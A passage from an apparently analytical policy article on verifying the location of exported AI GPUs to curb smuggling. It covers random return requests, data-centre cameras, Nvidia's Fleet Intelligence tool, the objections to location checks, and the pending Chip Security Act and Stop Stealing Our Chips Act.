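Avellar and Grunewald propose a cheaper check, the random return request. BIS would keep a register of chips and their owners, pick some serial numbers at random, and order the owners to send those chips to an American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would inspect the chips and send them back, and BIS could lend replacements in the meantime. They argue that this would add little to the work data centres already do. In a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American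 supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults.

The deadline is looser than it looks, since a flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about six hours. The idea works because the owner must use an established courier, whose records show where the parcel began. To hide that a chip was in China, the owner would have to smuggle it out of the country as well as in. Embassy staff would also need training to spot replicas and chips with a serial number that isn't theirs. Removing one chip from a liquid-cooled rack of 72, like the one traced to Shanghai, is probably a bigger job than the figures for A100s and H100s suggest.

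Cameras are another way to cover the time between visits. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends video feeds from tamper-evident cameras in data centres, alongside more in-person visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes monitoring the entrances through which chips come and go, and rates this as feasible within two years because data centres already have fences and cameras. The New York case supports using cameras, since the warehouse's own cameras recorded the staging, though nobody has suggested that the officer had access to the footage during his visit.

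To guard against faked live video, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the auditor control the connection, give unscripted instructions such as to hold up a code, and use cameras that sign their footage and are placed in view of one another. They also note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which relied on inspections of declared sites, failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. A camera in Company-1's warehouse could have shown servers leaving but not where they went.

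### Nvidia's software

Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 as an optional service for data centres that want to keep their GPUs running well. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, was right that this version was unlikely to stop smuggling, because operators could decline to install it.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that in November 2026 Nvidia began to require the previously optional Fleet Intelligence tool of Southeast Asian companies that want to become official Nvidia cloud partners. Partners get preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds outside the United States. It gave no starting date and did not say exactly how it will establish location in audits, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per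 i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted.

The missing method matters because it determines how easily a customer could fake a chip's location. The official who spoke to Reuters said in December 2025 that the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers would locate it about as accurately as other internet services can. That could mean timing signed replies from the chip, or little more than looking up its internet address, which a customer can disguise with a relay in the right country. Nvidia's technical account explains the signing of integrity measurements in detail, but its main point about location is that customers can view their GPUs by zones, such as groups of machines enrolled at the same site. If the customer decides which site a machine belongs to, the zone is only the customer's claim about its location, like an end-user statement.

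Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the tool, Tom's Hardware reports. The same article quotes Jensen Huang as saying of Megaspeed, "we've studied all their deployments of our GPUs and counted every one." Weeks later he told senators that somebody had blocked some of Nvidia's inspections there. Both statements could be true if Nvidia counted the GPUs remotely or before the inspections were blocked, but Huang would need to say what the counters checked.

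### Is it safe, private and cheap enough?

The security objection is that if a chip reports to its maker, the maker could also control it. After American legislators proposed location checks, Chinese authorities asked Nvidia about the security of its chips, and the company replied that they contain no kill switches or back doors. Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025) reports that Chinese regulators also asked about the tracking software. The software can't switch a GPU off or change the server's settings, and customers can inspect the code that runs on their machines because it is public.

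That is a good answer for the present software but a weaker one for some proposals. The unsigned procedure raises the possibility of slowing or disabling chips after failed checks, if the measurements first prove reliable. Such a feature would effectively be a kill switch, and a foreign government could reasonably object to it. An opponent who took control of it could disable data centres, whereas a location report would at most show him roughly where some GPUs are.

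Timing poses a modest privacy risk, since it reveals a chip's identity and rough position to the landmark but nothing about the work the chip does. Customers do have to let the landmarks' signals through their firewalls. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, including power use, temperature and how busy each GPU is, and a cloud company might not want its main supplier to have that information. An inspector who only wants to find missing chips doesn't need most of that data.

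Cost is the weakest objection to location verification. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the same report, give under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. That range matches 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The top of the range is about the price of four of the racks Indosat bought. Rented cloud servers might work instead, since a demonstration with Nvidia's H100 used Google's.

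In July 2025 trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the requirements were burdensome and needed a full feasibility review first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the idea, replied that Nvidia had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". Nvidia's product has largely settled that such checks can be built. It is still unclear whether they work against a determined cheat, because there seems to be no published test in which the operator of a large AI data centre tried to fool the landmarks.

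The remaining objection is that foreign buyers may turn to Huawei or other Chinese suppliers if they see American chips as surveillance devices. Transformer reported in 2025 that these suppliers were still far behind in quality and scale, which limits the danger for now. The risk is greater with governments that can choose among several suppliers than with a neocloud in Malaysia whose customers want Nvidia's GPUs.

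### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which prompted most of these arguments, is not yet law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a companion bill followed in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the New York charges. In early December congressional leaders agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, after Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval they needed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

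Accounts differ on what the Chip Security Act would require. Avellar and Grunewald quote language that would make exported chips carry "mechanisms that implement location verification", using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. In Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the House's China committee also describes a location requirement, and adds that manufacturers would have to report credible information about diversion. But ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version does not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, accepts some existing security practices, and lets the Commerce Secretary waive parts of the rules. Eastland says the version in the defence bill would require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring".

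The committee probably softened the bill before the vote, and Avellar and Grunewald may be quoting the earlier text. If so, whether the rule catches dummy servers will depend largely on what the Commerce Department accepts as inventory monitoring. Signed replies from the chips could expose a warehouse of dummies, but if a spreadsheet of serial numbers is enough, a customer could comply with the same evidence that Company-1 allegedly staged.

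The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a separate proposal, relies on informants instead of hardware. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, informants whose original information leads to a successful case would receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. Such a reward might tempt someone like Wang, the Super Micro manager who allegedly wanted a share of the resale instead of reporting it.
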